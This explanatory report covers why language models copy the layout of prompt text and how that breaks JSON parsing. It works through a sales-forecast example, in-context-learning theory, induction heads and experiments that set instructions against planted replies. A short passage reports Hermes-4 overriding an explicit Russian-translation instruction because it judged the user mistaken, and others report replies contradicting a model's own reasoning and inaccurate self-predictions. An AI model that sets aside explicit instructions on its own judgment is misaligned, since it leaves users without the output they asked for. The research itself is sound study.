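# Why language models copy the format of examples in a prompt, and what this does to machine-parsed output

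## What a program needs from a model's reply, and how a plain list can break it

Format copying is the tendency of a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to lay out its reply like text already in its prompt. This rarely bothers people, who can read a list as easily as a table and skip a stray opening sentence. But many applications pass the reply straight to other code, which stores it in a database or draws a chart from it. That code requires one exact notation and can't use a good answer written in any other.

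### How a model produces a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text: a common word, part of a rarer word, a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end, or until the reply reaches a length limit. For a prompt x and a reply made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, the probability of the whole reply is

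P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Every factor depends on the tokens chosen so far and on the prompt x, which includes any data as well as the instructions. In ordinary generation the model cannot remove a token it has already generated, so a reply that opens with a hyphen has to continue from it.

Developers usually divide the prompt into messages. A system message contains standing instructions, and a user message contains the request, often with data attached. In a conversation, the prompt also includes the earlier turns. Aalto University's *Building Applications with Large Language Models* teaches the usual arrangement, in which the program keeps a list that starts with the system message and appends each new message to it. Later prompts therefore include the model's own earlier replies, and the model can copy their layout too.

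Training sets a model's weights, the (typically billions of) numbers that determine its probabilities. A prompt doesn't change the weights, but it can still change the model's behaviour considerably, which researchers call in-context learning. Google Cloud's developer documentation page *Include few-shot examples* illustrates this with a request for a phone's technical specifications as structured data. The reply has capitalised field names such as "Network" and "Storage". When the prompt also includes one example, a description of a Wi-Fi router followed by the desired output with lower-case field names, the phone's fields come back as "network" and "storage", although nothing in the written instruction specifies lower case. In this report, an example is an input with its desired reply, which a developer puts in the prompt to show the model what to produce. Researchers also call it a "demonstration"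 or "shot".

### What the program does with the reply

A common notation for such replies is JSON, short for JavaScript Object Notation. Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, sets out the grammar, and it is small. A JSON value is a string in double quotation marks, a number, one of the words true, false and null, an array in square brackets, or an object in curly brackets. An object holds pairs of names and values, with a colon after each name and a comma between pairs:

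```
{"day": "Friday", "units": 47}
```

A parser is code that turns this text into data a program can work with. In Python, the function `json.loads` does this. For the line above, it returns a structure containing the number 47. If the text is not valid JSON, the function raises a `JSONDecodeError`, according to the documentation for Python's *json* module, and the program gets no data.

Valid JSON is not enough either, because the program needs particular fields. A schema is a formal description of the fields, types and limits that a reply must satisfy. Developers often write one in a notation that is itself JSON, and JSON Schema (2022) defines its keywords, each of which imposes a requirement on the data. A schema for a sales forecast could look like this:

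```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "day": {"type": "string"},
    "units": {"type": "integer"}
  },
  "required": ["day", "units"]
}
```

Without the last entry, an empty object would pass, because "properties" only restricts fields that are present. The code that compares parsed data with a schema is called a validator.

Developers tend to use a shorthand for the schema in the prompt, such as `{"day": string, "units": integer}`. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a sample prompt like this for a code-review tool, with "int" in place of a line number. The validator checks replies against the full schema, not the shorthand. The guide also advises developers to validate every reply in code, whatever the prompt says.

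### A sales forecast that does not parse

Suppose a small shop wants a forecast of Friday's sales. This example and its model replies are invented, but the error message is what Python gives for this text. The application sends the following prompt. The opening instruction about JSON is the system message, and everything from "Past sales" onwards is the user message.

```
You forecast sales for a small shop. Reply only with JSON
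in this form: {"day": string, "units": integer}

Past sales:
- Monday: 42
- Tuesday: 38
- Wednesday: 45
- Thursday: 44

Forecast the sales for Friday.
```

The four lines with hyphens are past data, meaning earlier records that the prompt supplies as information and not as a model for the reply. The reply follows their layout anyway:

```
- Friday: 47
```

The program hands this to `json.loads`, which raises an error:

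```
json.decoder.JSONDecodeError: Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)
```

The parser failed on the first character. A hyphen at the start of a JSON text can only be a minus sign, and Bray's grammar requires a digit directly after it, but here a space follows. A reply of "-47", with the hyphen meant as a bullet, would parse as minus forty-seven, which is arguably worse than an error. The error message is not much help, because Python gives the same one for a reply that opens with "Here is the forecast" or with a code fence, the triple backticks that models often put around JSON.

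Forty-seven may be a sensible forecast. It is slightly above the week's best day so far, and a shopkeeper could read it and order stock, but the program cannot use it.

Here is the same prompt with the past data written in the requested schema:

```
You forecast sales for a small shop. Reply only with JSON
in this form: {"day": string, "units": integer}

Past sales:
{"day": "Monday", "units": 42}
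{"day": "Tuesday", "units": 38}
{"day": "Wednesday", "units": 45}
{"day": "Thursday", "units": 44}

Forecast the sales for Friday.
```

The instruction and figures are the same, and only the layout of the records differs. The records are still past data rather than examples, because none of them pairs an input with its desired reply. An example would be last week's four records followed by the forecast object for that Friday. But each record now has the same shape as the desired reply, so a model that copies the layout produces something the parser can read. If the model continues the series to Saturday, however, the reply contains two objects in a row, which is not valid JSON either.

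### Four outcomes

A reply to either prompt can end up in one of four ways.

| Outcome | Reply | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Parse failure | `- Friday: 47` | The parser raises an error |
| Schema violation | `{"Friday": 47}` | The parser accepts it; the validator rejects it |
| Valid but wrong | `{"day": "Monday", "units": 42}` | Both accept it; it repeats a past record |
| Usable | `{"day": "Friday", "units": 47}` | Both accept it, and it answers the request |

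A parse failure is a reply that the program cannot read as the expected format. The number of parse failures depends on the parser as well as the model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports a case in which Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, was supposed to return a JSON array of travel destinations. One reply began as a numbered list with "Summer Vacation" as a bold heading. Others were descriptive prose or broke off at the length limit. The original code, which looked for JSON between brackets, succeeded in 3 of 20 cases, while more tolerant parsing succeeded in 20 of 20.

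A reply with a schema violation can be parsed, but it breaks a rule of the schema. The reply `{"Friday": 47}` keeps the list's pairing of a day with a number and puts braces around it, so the program finds neither a "day" field nor a "units" field. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a similar real case in a mobile app where a small model supplies words and hints. The model returned well-formed JSON with the field names "palabra" and "dicas" where the program expected "word" and "hints", apparently because it applied an instruction about the output language to the field names as well.

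How a reply fails, or whether it fails at all, can depend on the JSON specification and the validator. A bare `47` counts as a schema violation rather than a parsing error because the current JSON standard accepts a lone number as a complete text, though some earlier specifications required an object or an array. JSON Schema rejects `"units": "47"` because the number is in quotation marks, but Pydantic, a popular validation library for Python, converts the string to a number in its default mode and accepts it.

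A valid but wrong reply satisfies the schema but has incorrect contents. The one in the table contains Monday's sales presented as a forecast. In general, a schema validator can't be expected to catch this kind of error. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard still in progress, requires validation to depend only on the schema and the input, so a validator can't consult the sales records or the calendar. Even with those, nobody can know before Friday evening whether a forecast of 47 was right. "Usable" therefore has to mean that the reply parses, satisfies the schema and is correct as far as anyone can check when it arrives.

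A model can answer correctly in a form that a program can't read. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues gave 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a short prompt that requested a JSON object containing the reasoning and the answer. The model got 95.7% of the answers right, but it put its JSON in code fences, and the strict parser rejected every reply. With a revised prompt that explicitly forbade the fence, about 95% of the replies were both correct and readable. The original prompt had no fence in it to copy, and Galeone and colleagues attributed the fence to the model's default behavior. So a reply in the wrong format is not, by itself, evidence of format copying.

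Newer models still fail to follow demanding schemas reliably. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 with prompt-only enforcement, which means stating the schema in the prompt and checking the reply afterwards. Of 3,997 attempts, 1,126 (28%) failed the check, but the attempts include retries after earlier failures, so 28% is not the chance that a first reply fails. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Prompting best practices*, describes its newer models as able to match complex schemas reliably when told to, especially with retries. Verma's schemas may explain the difference, since they had strict patterns for identifiers and caps on text length. A two-field forecast is much simpler. Verma did not test constrained decoding, which developers can also use to block, at each step of generation, every token that would break the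 schema.

### Two claims to test

The sales example rests on two claims about how models behave, and a constructed example cannot support either of them.

One claim is that the layout of past data influences the layout of the reply. Anthropic comes close to saying this in its guide, which warns that a prompt's formatting style "might influence" the response's style and suggests, for instance, removing markdown from the prompt to get less markdown back. This is a vendor's hedged advice about style in general, not about sales records and JSON. Models do sometimes return lists when developers request JSON. *LFOSum* (2024), a study of opinion summaries, names bullet points among its common parsing errors, but remarks only that people often write pros and cons that way and does not trace the bullets to the prompt's layout. In the travel case with Llama-3.1-8B, the lists are attributed to the model's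 small size.

The other claim is that examples in the requested schema make a reply more likely to parse. Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer output format. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025) reports that unreadable replies from a Llama-3 model fell from 16% to 2% after its team put every example answer in a fenced JSON block. The team also told the model to output only valid JSON, so the drop can't be attributed to the examples alone. Examples also don't guarantee the right format. The bullet points in *LFOSum* appeared even though the project's methods included a JSON instruction, a sample structure and examples in the desired format.

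The two sales prompts above differ only in the layout of four lines, so running both on a particular model would be a fair test of the claim about past data for that model. Testing the claim about examples requires another pair of prompts, with the same written instruction in both and an example in only one of them.

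## Why models repeat the format they are shown

Format copying probably starts with pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of a model's training. The training software runs the model over a huge collection of documents and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next. The usual penalty for each token is −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to that token.

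Most documents keep their layout for long stretches. A packing list with four hyphenated lines usually has a hyphen at the start of the fifth, and a data file with a hundred lines of JSON rarely switches to prose on the next. During training, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gives that fifth hyphen a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if it gives 0.1. Over enough documents, these penalties push the weights towards continuing whatever layout the text already has. Developers later train the model to answer requests instead of just continuing text, but this training starts from weights that already favour keeping the same layout.

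How strongly a model relies on its prompt depends on its training data. Earlier work found that in-context learning appears when the data have certain statistical properties and can fade with more training. *Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) builds on these findings by analysing a simplified model, in which a gate chooses between a prediction from the weights and one from the prompt, to work out when each develops. In a full language model, further training on different collections of prompts produced similar shifts. Two versions of the same commercial model could therefore differ in how much they copy.

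### In-context learning as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, express the idea mathematically. They assume that every training document has a hidden "concept", which determines what tends to follow what. Wikipedia biographies, for instance, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. After lines stating that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, OpenAI's GPT-3 gives "Polish" as the most probable next word after "Marie Curie was".

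Written as a sum over possible concepts, the account is

P(reply | prompt) = Σ P(reply | concept, prompt) · P(concept | prompt)

The prompt's layout can matter through the second factor. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how this could work for the shop's sales forecast. Suppose only two concepts are possible: documents in which a JSON object comes next, and documents in which the list continues. The written instruction sets the odds at 20 to 1 in favour of JSON, and each hyphenated line is twice as likely in the second kind of document as in the first. By Bayes' rule, each line then halves the odds of JSON.

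| List items in the prompt | Odds of JSON | Probability of JSON |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 4 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.625 to 1 | 38% |

With the shop's four records, the model is about equally likely to produce a list or JSON, and a fifth record makes the list more likely. If the records were JSON objects and each one doubled the odds of JSON instead, four of them would raise the probability of JSON to 99.7%.

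The constant halving is the least realistic part. After two hyphenated lines, a third is likely in either kind of document, so the third should shift the odds less than the first did, and a real curve would probably flatten. Nobody knows a given model's starting odds either.

Xie and colleagues' proof has the same structure. After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one changes by a factor of exp(n · r), where r is the average evidence per example. In the toy calculation, r is −ln 2, or about −0.69, for JSON relative to the list. If r stays negative for every wrong concept, their weights shrink towards zero and the model's prediction becomes the best possible one. But prompts don't look like training documents, where "German" is hardly ever followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the model still infers the right concept if each example carries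 more information about it than these unnatural joins destroy, and longer examples carry more information.

However, the proof assumes that the separator between examples, such as a line break, is not much more likely under one concept than another. In format copying, the separators, hyphens and braces are the evidence of which concept applies. The theorem therefore supports the story about the shop only by analogy.

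Xie and colleagues also tested the account by changing the training data. They generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts, trained small models on it and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number of examples and their length. Extra examples did not help when the training text came from a single concept, or when it contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order. So in these small models, the mixture of different kinds of documents caused the in-context learning. The experiments did not test large commercial models, so the claim that they learn the same way is an inference.

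Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, reach a compatible result in a different mathematical framework: if the training data are a mixture of tasks, a prompt's examples mainly identify the task and do little to teach it. Whether large models are literally Bayesian is disputed. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which Bayesian predictions must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Under this property, adding observations simulated from the current forecast to the data should, on average, leave the forecast unchanged. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) still models a reply as inference over hidden concepts. The dispute matters little for format copying. More text in one layout makes that layout more probable in the reply, and a model could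 behave this way without following Bayes' rule exactly.

### Copying a token and carrying a task

The Bayesian account describes what a model computes but doesn't explain how the model computes it. Researchers have looked for the mechanism in transformers, the design behind most current language models. A transformer is a stack of layers, each containing several attention heads. While the model processes a token, an attention head assigns a weight to each earlier token and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the current position.

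One type of head can copy. Olsson and colleagues studied it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Suppose the text contains the shop's four records, each on a new line, and the current token is another line break. An induction head then works as follows:

1. In an earlier layer, another head has recorded at each position which token came just before it. The position of each hyphen now holds the information that a line break preceded it.
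2. At the current line break, the induction head searches for positions with that information. It finds the hyphens and puts most of its attention on them.
3. The head copies the hyphen's identity to the current position, which raises the probability of a hyphen as the next token.

The mechanism needs at least two layers because the position the head attends to depends on the token before that position. It also applies to formats other than lists. If the records were JSON objects, the same head would raise the probability of an opening brace.

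In many chat applications, though, the text just before the reply is a marker that opens the model's turn. At the first reply, no earlier marker precedes a hyphen, so exact matching may not explain why the shop's reply opens with one. It could explain a hyphen later in the conversation, if the previous reply began with one. Similarly, a failed reply that stays in the prompt during a retry gives the head something to copy. These are deductions from the mechanism and not measurements.

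The case for induction heads as a cause of in-context learning rests partly on ablation, disabling part of a model to see what gets worse. Olsson and colleagues worked largely with small models of one to three layers. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads emerged at the same point in training as an improvement in this measure, and removing them made it worse. The measure is slightly odd because disabling most other heads appeared to increase it, apparently because context can help more when a model is worse at ordinary prediction.

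This simple kind of induction head can only promote a token that is already in the text. If a prompt pairs "hot" with "cold" and "tall" with "short" and then gives "wet", there is no "dry" to copy. Todd and colleagues, and separately Hendel and colleagues, found a mechanism called a function vector that can handle such cases. Researchers compute one by averaging the output of certain heads over many prompts that demonstrate a task. When they add this vector to the model's computation on a prompt without examples, the model performs the task. The vector represents something like "give the opposite" rather than a particular token.

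In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model ten input-output pairs and a new input, and disabled between 1% and 20% of its heads. Both types seemed to matter at first, but heads that score high as one type tend to score fairly high as the other. When they disabled induction heads but spared the top function vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did from losing random heads. Disabling function vector heads but sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

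Olsson and colleagues' measure gave the opposite result in all but the smaller models. In those larger models, induction heads mattered more, though the difference shrank as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the two measures capture different abilities. They also found that many function vector heads start training as induction heads and later change type, but that no heads changed in the other direction.

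Induction heads may still matter for format copying, since continuing a list is arguably closer to predicting the 500th token of a document than to finding an antonym. The ablations show that these heads affect the two scores, but neither score measures whether a reply has bullets or braces. Function vectors might carry an instruction like "answer as a JSON object", but Yin and Steinhardt's tasks did not test output format. *Illusion or Algorithm?* describes even the general mechanism of in-context learning as controversial and poorly understood.

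### What examples teach

Other studies edit the examples without changing the model. The best-known results come from models that are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but the experimental designs are still instructive.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six language models, up to the size of GPT-3, with two prediction methods each. The 26 datasets covered classification and multiple-choice questions, such as whether a review is positive. They normally put 16 examples in a prompt and compared correct labels with labels drawn at random, so that a positive review might be labeled "negative". Random labels lowered most models' scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. Even prompts with only wrong labels did better than prompts with no examples.

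The models' performance depended on the form of the examples. When Min and colleagues showed only the inputs or only the labels, the models performed about as well as they did with no examples, or worse. In one of the models, random sentences paired with random permitted labels kept 95% of the benefit of real examples in classification. Min and colleagues suggest that a series of input-label pairs triggers the model to copy the overall format and complete the last pair.

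The result has exceptions. One model lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial phrases, and Min and colleagues acknowledge that systematically reversed labels did substantial harm in later work by Kim and colleagues. A more important limit for machine-parsed output is that Min and colleagues' software only compared the permitted answers and took the best-scoring one. The models never wrote a free reply, so a parse failure was impossible. "Format" in this study means the pairing of inputs with labels, not a notation like JSON.

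*Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on nine classification datasets and let them write their own replies. All four had been trained to follow instructions. Two were OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family, one was from Meta and one was from Mistral. A script then searched each reply for a permitted label. A reply could fail by giving a label outside the permitted set, such as "neutral" where only "positive" and "negative" were allowed. It could also fail by giving an acceptable answer in wording the script didn't recognise, such as "none-entailment" for "non-entailment".

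Comparing replies with and without five random examples, Long and colleagues split the gain in accuracy into three parts:

- Label space is the gain from replies that moved into the permitted set. It averaged 6 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model.
- Label format is the gain from replies that moved into recognisable wording. It averaged 2 to 5 points.
- Discrimination is the gain from better choices among replies that were readable all along. It averaged between −2 and +1 points.

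The split is approximate. For ChatGPT, the three parts add up to about 15 points, while Long and colleagues report a total gain of 19. The gains also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. Most of Mistral's label-space gain came from one dataset, in which the task is to sort questions into six types. On that dataset, the share of readable replies rose from 9% without examples to 86% with them.

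For someone who builds a parser, the share of readable replies is the most useful number. Long and colleagues also measured it with a more detailed written instruction that listed the permitted labels:

| Model | Basic prompt | Detailed instruction | Five examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 79% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 81% | 99% | 97% | 99% |
| Mistral 7B | 81% | 92% | 95% | 98% |
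| Llama 2 13B | 76% | 87% | 97% | 98% |

Examples made replies much easier to parse in all four models. A one-sentence instruction did the same for the two OpenAI models, and adding examples to it changed little. The open models gained more from the examples. Because the experiment varied the prompt and measured parsing, it is more direct evidence that examples help than anything from the circuit studies. But the replies were short labels, not JSON objects with several fields.

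The study also offers an explanation for Min and colleagues' result. When Long and colleagues replaced the correct labels with wrong ones, the share of ChatGPT's replies that became readable fell only from 18.7% to 18.3%. Discrimination got worse, but it had contributed so little to the total gain that the gain shrank only slightly. An example with a wrong answer can still teach the right format, so a better parse rate isn't evidence that the examples are correct.

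### More examples and unfamiliar tasks

These findings suggest that examples mostly point a model to something it can already do. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025; last revised February 2026) tested tasks where this should be harder. The tasks, often written in arbitrary symbols, included checking whether a binary string has an even number of zeros and whether a path leads through a maze. Four models, including GPT-4o, each made 1.89 million predictions from prompts with up to 100 examples.

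In the earlier work by Min and colleagues, accuracy improved little beyond eight examples, whereas de Wynter's average accuracies peaked at 50 to 100. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. A model has already learned to recognize a positive review in pretraining, so a few examples are enough to show which labels to use. With an unfamiliar puzzle, it has to infer much more of the rule from the prompt.

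De Wynter also replaced the words of the task description with random ones. This greatly reduced accuracy when the prompt had few examples, but with more examples, accuracy came close to that of the meaningful prompts. The paper includes a calculation like the toy one above, in which the instruction and every example each contribute one factor to the probability of an answer, so the instruction's share approaches zero as examples are added. This assumes that the instruction weighs no more than a single example. De Wynter's prompts specified the output format, in words or through the examples, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when examples and a format instruction disagree.

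Very few examples could be worse than none. De Wynter counted a reply in the wrong format as a wrong answer. Prompts with two examples and no description gave the lowest average accuracy in five of the nine tasks, partly because of parsing errors. In one maze task, average accuracy was 9% with two examples and 77% with a hundred. Two examples without a description were often not enough to establish the answer format for the models tested. De Wynter left out reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps by default before answering, so these results may not apply to them.

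De Wynter concludes that models detect regularities in a prompt and focus too much on incidental ones. In Min and colleagues' experiments, the form of the examples improved models' performance even when the labels were random. The studies disagree about how much a model can learn from a prompt, but both are consistent with models picking up layout whether or not the developer meant it as a guide.

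### Copying style as well as layout

Models also pick up the style of their examples. Long and colleagues rewrote the example answers for summarising and story-writing tasks, making them more formal or changing them to the active or passive voice. The models' outputs then mostly overlapped less with the reference answers, and the formal examples had the largest effect. Long and colleagues take this as a sign that the models mimicked the new style, though they measured overlap, not style itself.

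In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) measured how closely language models match another speaker's style. Sixteen versions of Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 took over one speaker's turns in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews. Blevins and colleagues compared each new turn with the other speaker's previous one in length, vocabulary, proper nouns and the use of small words like articles and pronouns. The length score was 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the lengths of the two turns, so a 10-word answer to a 20-word remark scores 0.67.

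Blevins and colleagues found that in 81% of the combinations of model and dataset, the model's turns matched the previous speaker's length significantly better than random turns from the same dataset did. People adapt to each other too, but the models matched length more closely than the original human speaker in 62.5% of the combinations, and reused more of the other speaker's words in 79%. The study compared turns in existing dialogues and didn't test whether changing a dialogue would change the model's reply.

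The instruction-trained versions generally copied less than the versions with pretraining alone. Blevins and colleagues think this is because pretraining rewards a close fit to the input, while the later training encourages new information. One exception was proper nouns, which the instruction-trained versions repeated from the previous turn significantly more often than people did.

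## When shown examples outweigh written instructions

In most of the experiments so far, the examples and the instruction agreed, or one of them was missing. The shop's first prompt is a harder case because the instruction is to return JSON, but the records form a list. In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) created conflicts between an instruction and a pattern and measured how often 13 models followed the instruction.

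### An instruction against planted replies

In each trial, the user's first message told the model how to answer every question in the conversation, for instance with "USA". Factual questions followed, each with a reply that Camassa and Shiller had written in advance, such as "EU". These planted replies were in the assistant's turns, so they looked like the model's own. After 1 to 50 of them, the model answered a new question itself. Its reply scored 1 if it followed the instruction and 0 if it followed the planted pattern.

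Each model completed 420 trials for every pairing of an instruction with a pattern, with 35 sets of questions at each of 12 conversation lengths. In five pairings, the model had to give the same word or sentence every time, and a script accepted only an exact match, ignoring spaces and punctuation. The other eight required a full reply to each question. The instruction might ask for a Russian translation when the planted replies were in French, or for a casual tone when the planted replies were academic. Software identified the language of a translation, and another language model judged the tone.

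On average, the models followed the instruction in 27% of the fixed-output trials and 43% of the full-reply trials. This table shows seven of them, with the number of planted replies at which each model's average first dropped to 50% or lower:

| Model | Fixed outputs | Drops to 50% at | Full replies | Drops to 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | never | 70% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
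| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Hermes-4 70B, no reasoning | 2% | 1 | 4% | 1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

With fixed outputs, four of the 13 models dropped to 50% or lower after a single planted reply, and nine had done so by the third. The averages make the models look somewhat better than they should, because half of the 12 conversation lengths had eight planted replies or fewer. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, averaged 57% on full replies, but it fell from 100% at the start to nearly zero after 50 planted replies. All 13 models predate the paper's release in May 2026, so current models may rank quite differently.

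Longer conversations put more text between the instruction and the final reply, which may explain part of the decline. Camassa and Shiller did not test for this by running equally long conversations without a competing pattern. However, the added text can hardly explain the drop after one reply.

Compliance also depended on what the instruction asked the model to say. Claude Opus 4.6 followed fixed-output instructions 87% of the time when they asked for a true statement or a friendly one ("I love being helpful"), and 6% of the time when they asked for the opposite. Its 49% average combines these two very different results, and an instruction to use JSON is not like either kind of instruction.

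The test closest to a conflict of formats involved programming languages. The model had to answer questions such as "How do you reverse a string?" in JavaScript after planted answers in Python, or the reverse. Answers in either language can be correct, as with a list and a JSON object. A script identified the language from its keywords and syntax. Camassa and Shiller chart the results but don't print the numbers, so the nearest printed figure is the 43% for all eight full-reply pairings. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) includes a conflict between JSON and markdown, but it is between two written instructions, not an instruction and a pattern.

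### Repeated replies and varied ones

Full replies differ from fixed outputs such as "EU" in at least two ways. The model has to engage with the question to write a full reply, and the planted replies vary from turn to turn. Camassa and Shiller gave three of the models two further tasks to find out which difference mattered.

In one task, the model had to read each question and classify it as "science" or "humanities", after planted replies that were all the single word "economics". In the other, it had to ignore the question and write one to three sentences about an animal after varied planted passages about geography, or about geography after varied passages about animals.

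| Task | Gemma-3 27B | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "USA" against "EU" | 8% | 10% | 99% | 39% |
| Classify the question | 20% | 17% | 93% | 43% |
| Animals, after geography | 40% | 94% | 73% | 69% |
| Geography, after animals | 42% | 79% | 51% | 57% |
| Eight full-reply pairings | 38% | 57% | 70% | 55% |

Classification scored about as low as the fixed outputs, and the random facts scored at least as high as the full replies. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety, rather than engagement with the question, keeps the model following the instruction. They suggest that induction heads easily copy a repeated token, while function vectors may have more influence when the text varies, but they did not examine the models' internals.

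The evidence for variety comes from two models, but Llama 3.3 showed the opposite pattern and followed the instruction far more often on the one-word tasks than on the passages. The passages were also longer and more natural than a single word, so length, rather than variety, could explain the difference.

JSON has features of both kinds of reply, since its braces and field names repeat exactly while its values change. A list of sales is similar, with the same hyphen in front of different days and numbers. The model mostly chooses between the two notations at the first token, which is the same in every list. A conflict between a list and JSON could therefore behave more like "USA" against "EU" than like a translation. This is a guess based on the structure of the replies, and one reason to doubt it is that the full-reply tasks included program code, which also has repetitive syntax. The values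 in JSON may also vary less than expected. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found that answers became less diverse when the prompt asked for a structured format, such as a one-field JSON object.

### What strengthens the instruction

Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without reasoning, and reasoning helped both considerably. Hermes-4 70B, an open model from Nous Research, rose from 2% to 68% on fixed outputs and from 4% to 60% on full replies. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% on full replies and reached 64% on fixed outputs.

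GPT-5.2's score on fixed outputs without reasoning is unclear. The paper's main results and its section on self-prediction both put it at 10% over the five fixed-output pairings. The comparison with reasoning puts it at 17%, apparently for the same pairings, without explaining the difference. In the follow-up experiment, 10% is the score for "USA" against "EU" alone and 17% is the score for classification, so the comparison may have used a number from the wrong condition. Reasoning adds 54 points if the 10% figure is right and 47 if the 17% figure is right, a large gain either way.

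The reply did not always follow from the reasoning. In one trial with Hermes-4, the instruction was to answer "USA" and the planted replies were "EU". The model correctly concluded in its reasoning that every answer from then on should be "USA", but it replied "EU". A log of the reasoning is therefore poor evidence that the output has the right format.

Camassa and Shiller also compared three versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, each saved at a different stage of training. After training on sample conversations only, the model followed the instruction in 4% of trials, both on fixed outputs and on full replies. Training on pairs of better and worse replies raised this to 11% on fixed outputs and 22% on full replies. A final stage, which rewarded answers that software could verify as correct, brought no further gain. The gain from preference training was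 largest in short conversations. With one planted reply, the score on fixed outputs rose from 43% to 85%, but with 16 planted replies all three versions scored zero.

The models' scores on fixed outputs did not correlate significantly with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, or IFBench, a test of following instructions. On full replies, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, just short of statistical significance. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a developer can't assume that a model that ranks high on a leaderboard will keep to the requested format.

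Asking a model whether it will follow the instruction isn't a reliable check either. When Camassa and Shiller had models predict this, Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction in 14% of trials and then did so in 93%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally followed the instruction in 41% of trials, but in 14% after making a prediction.

Adding an explicit warning to the instruction had mixed effects in a smaller experiment with six models. The models were told that the user would write some of the assistant's replies, and that they should still give the target answer once those replies stopped. Five models improved, with Gemma-3 12B rising from 14% to 54%. Llama 3.3 fell from 100% to 52%, which Camassa and Shiller attribute to noise from the small sample. The average gain was 8 points, with a confidence interval from −25 to 41.

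### When it makes sense to trust the examples

In another Hermes-4 trial, the instruction was to translate questions into Russian, but 43 planted replies had translated them into French. In its reasoning, the model compared the two options at length, concluded that the user must have made a mistake in the instruction, and chose French. The experiment scored this as wrong, though a user who has accepted 43 French translations without complaint may well want another.

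Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, work out how much weight a written task description should get relative to examples. They extend the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues by treating the description as prior information about the task. They characterize a description by its specificity, meaning how little it leaves open, and its reliability p, the probability that it is about the right task. Its value is the number of extra examples that would reduce prediction error by the same amount.

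They calculate this for linear regression, where the task is a hidden list of d numbers and the description gives an estimate of each. If the estimates are typically off by τ, the description's precision is c = 1/τ². When little else is known about the task, a fully reliable description is worth about

c + d + 1 examples.

With five hidden numbers and estimates that are off by about 0.1, c is 100 and the description is worth about 106 examples. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to a different task, it is worth only about 4.7 examples before any are shown, and greater precision barely raises that number. Examples can restore the description's value by showing whether it fits. After 100 examples, the same description is worth another 83.5 examples.

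Even when a JSON instruction is correct, a model can only estimate whether it is, and that estimate depends on the model's training. Nguyen and colleagues trained small transformers on descriptions that described the right task 90% of the time. The transformers gave descriptions a weight of about 0.88, even in a test where every description was right. If a commercial model's training data contain many outdated or misplaced instructions, the model could learn to give less weight to correct ones.

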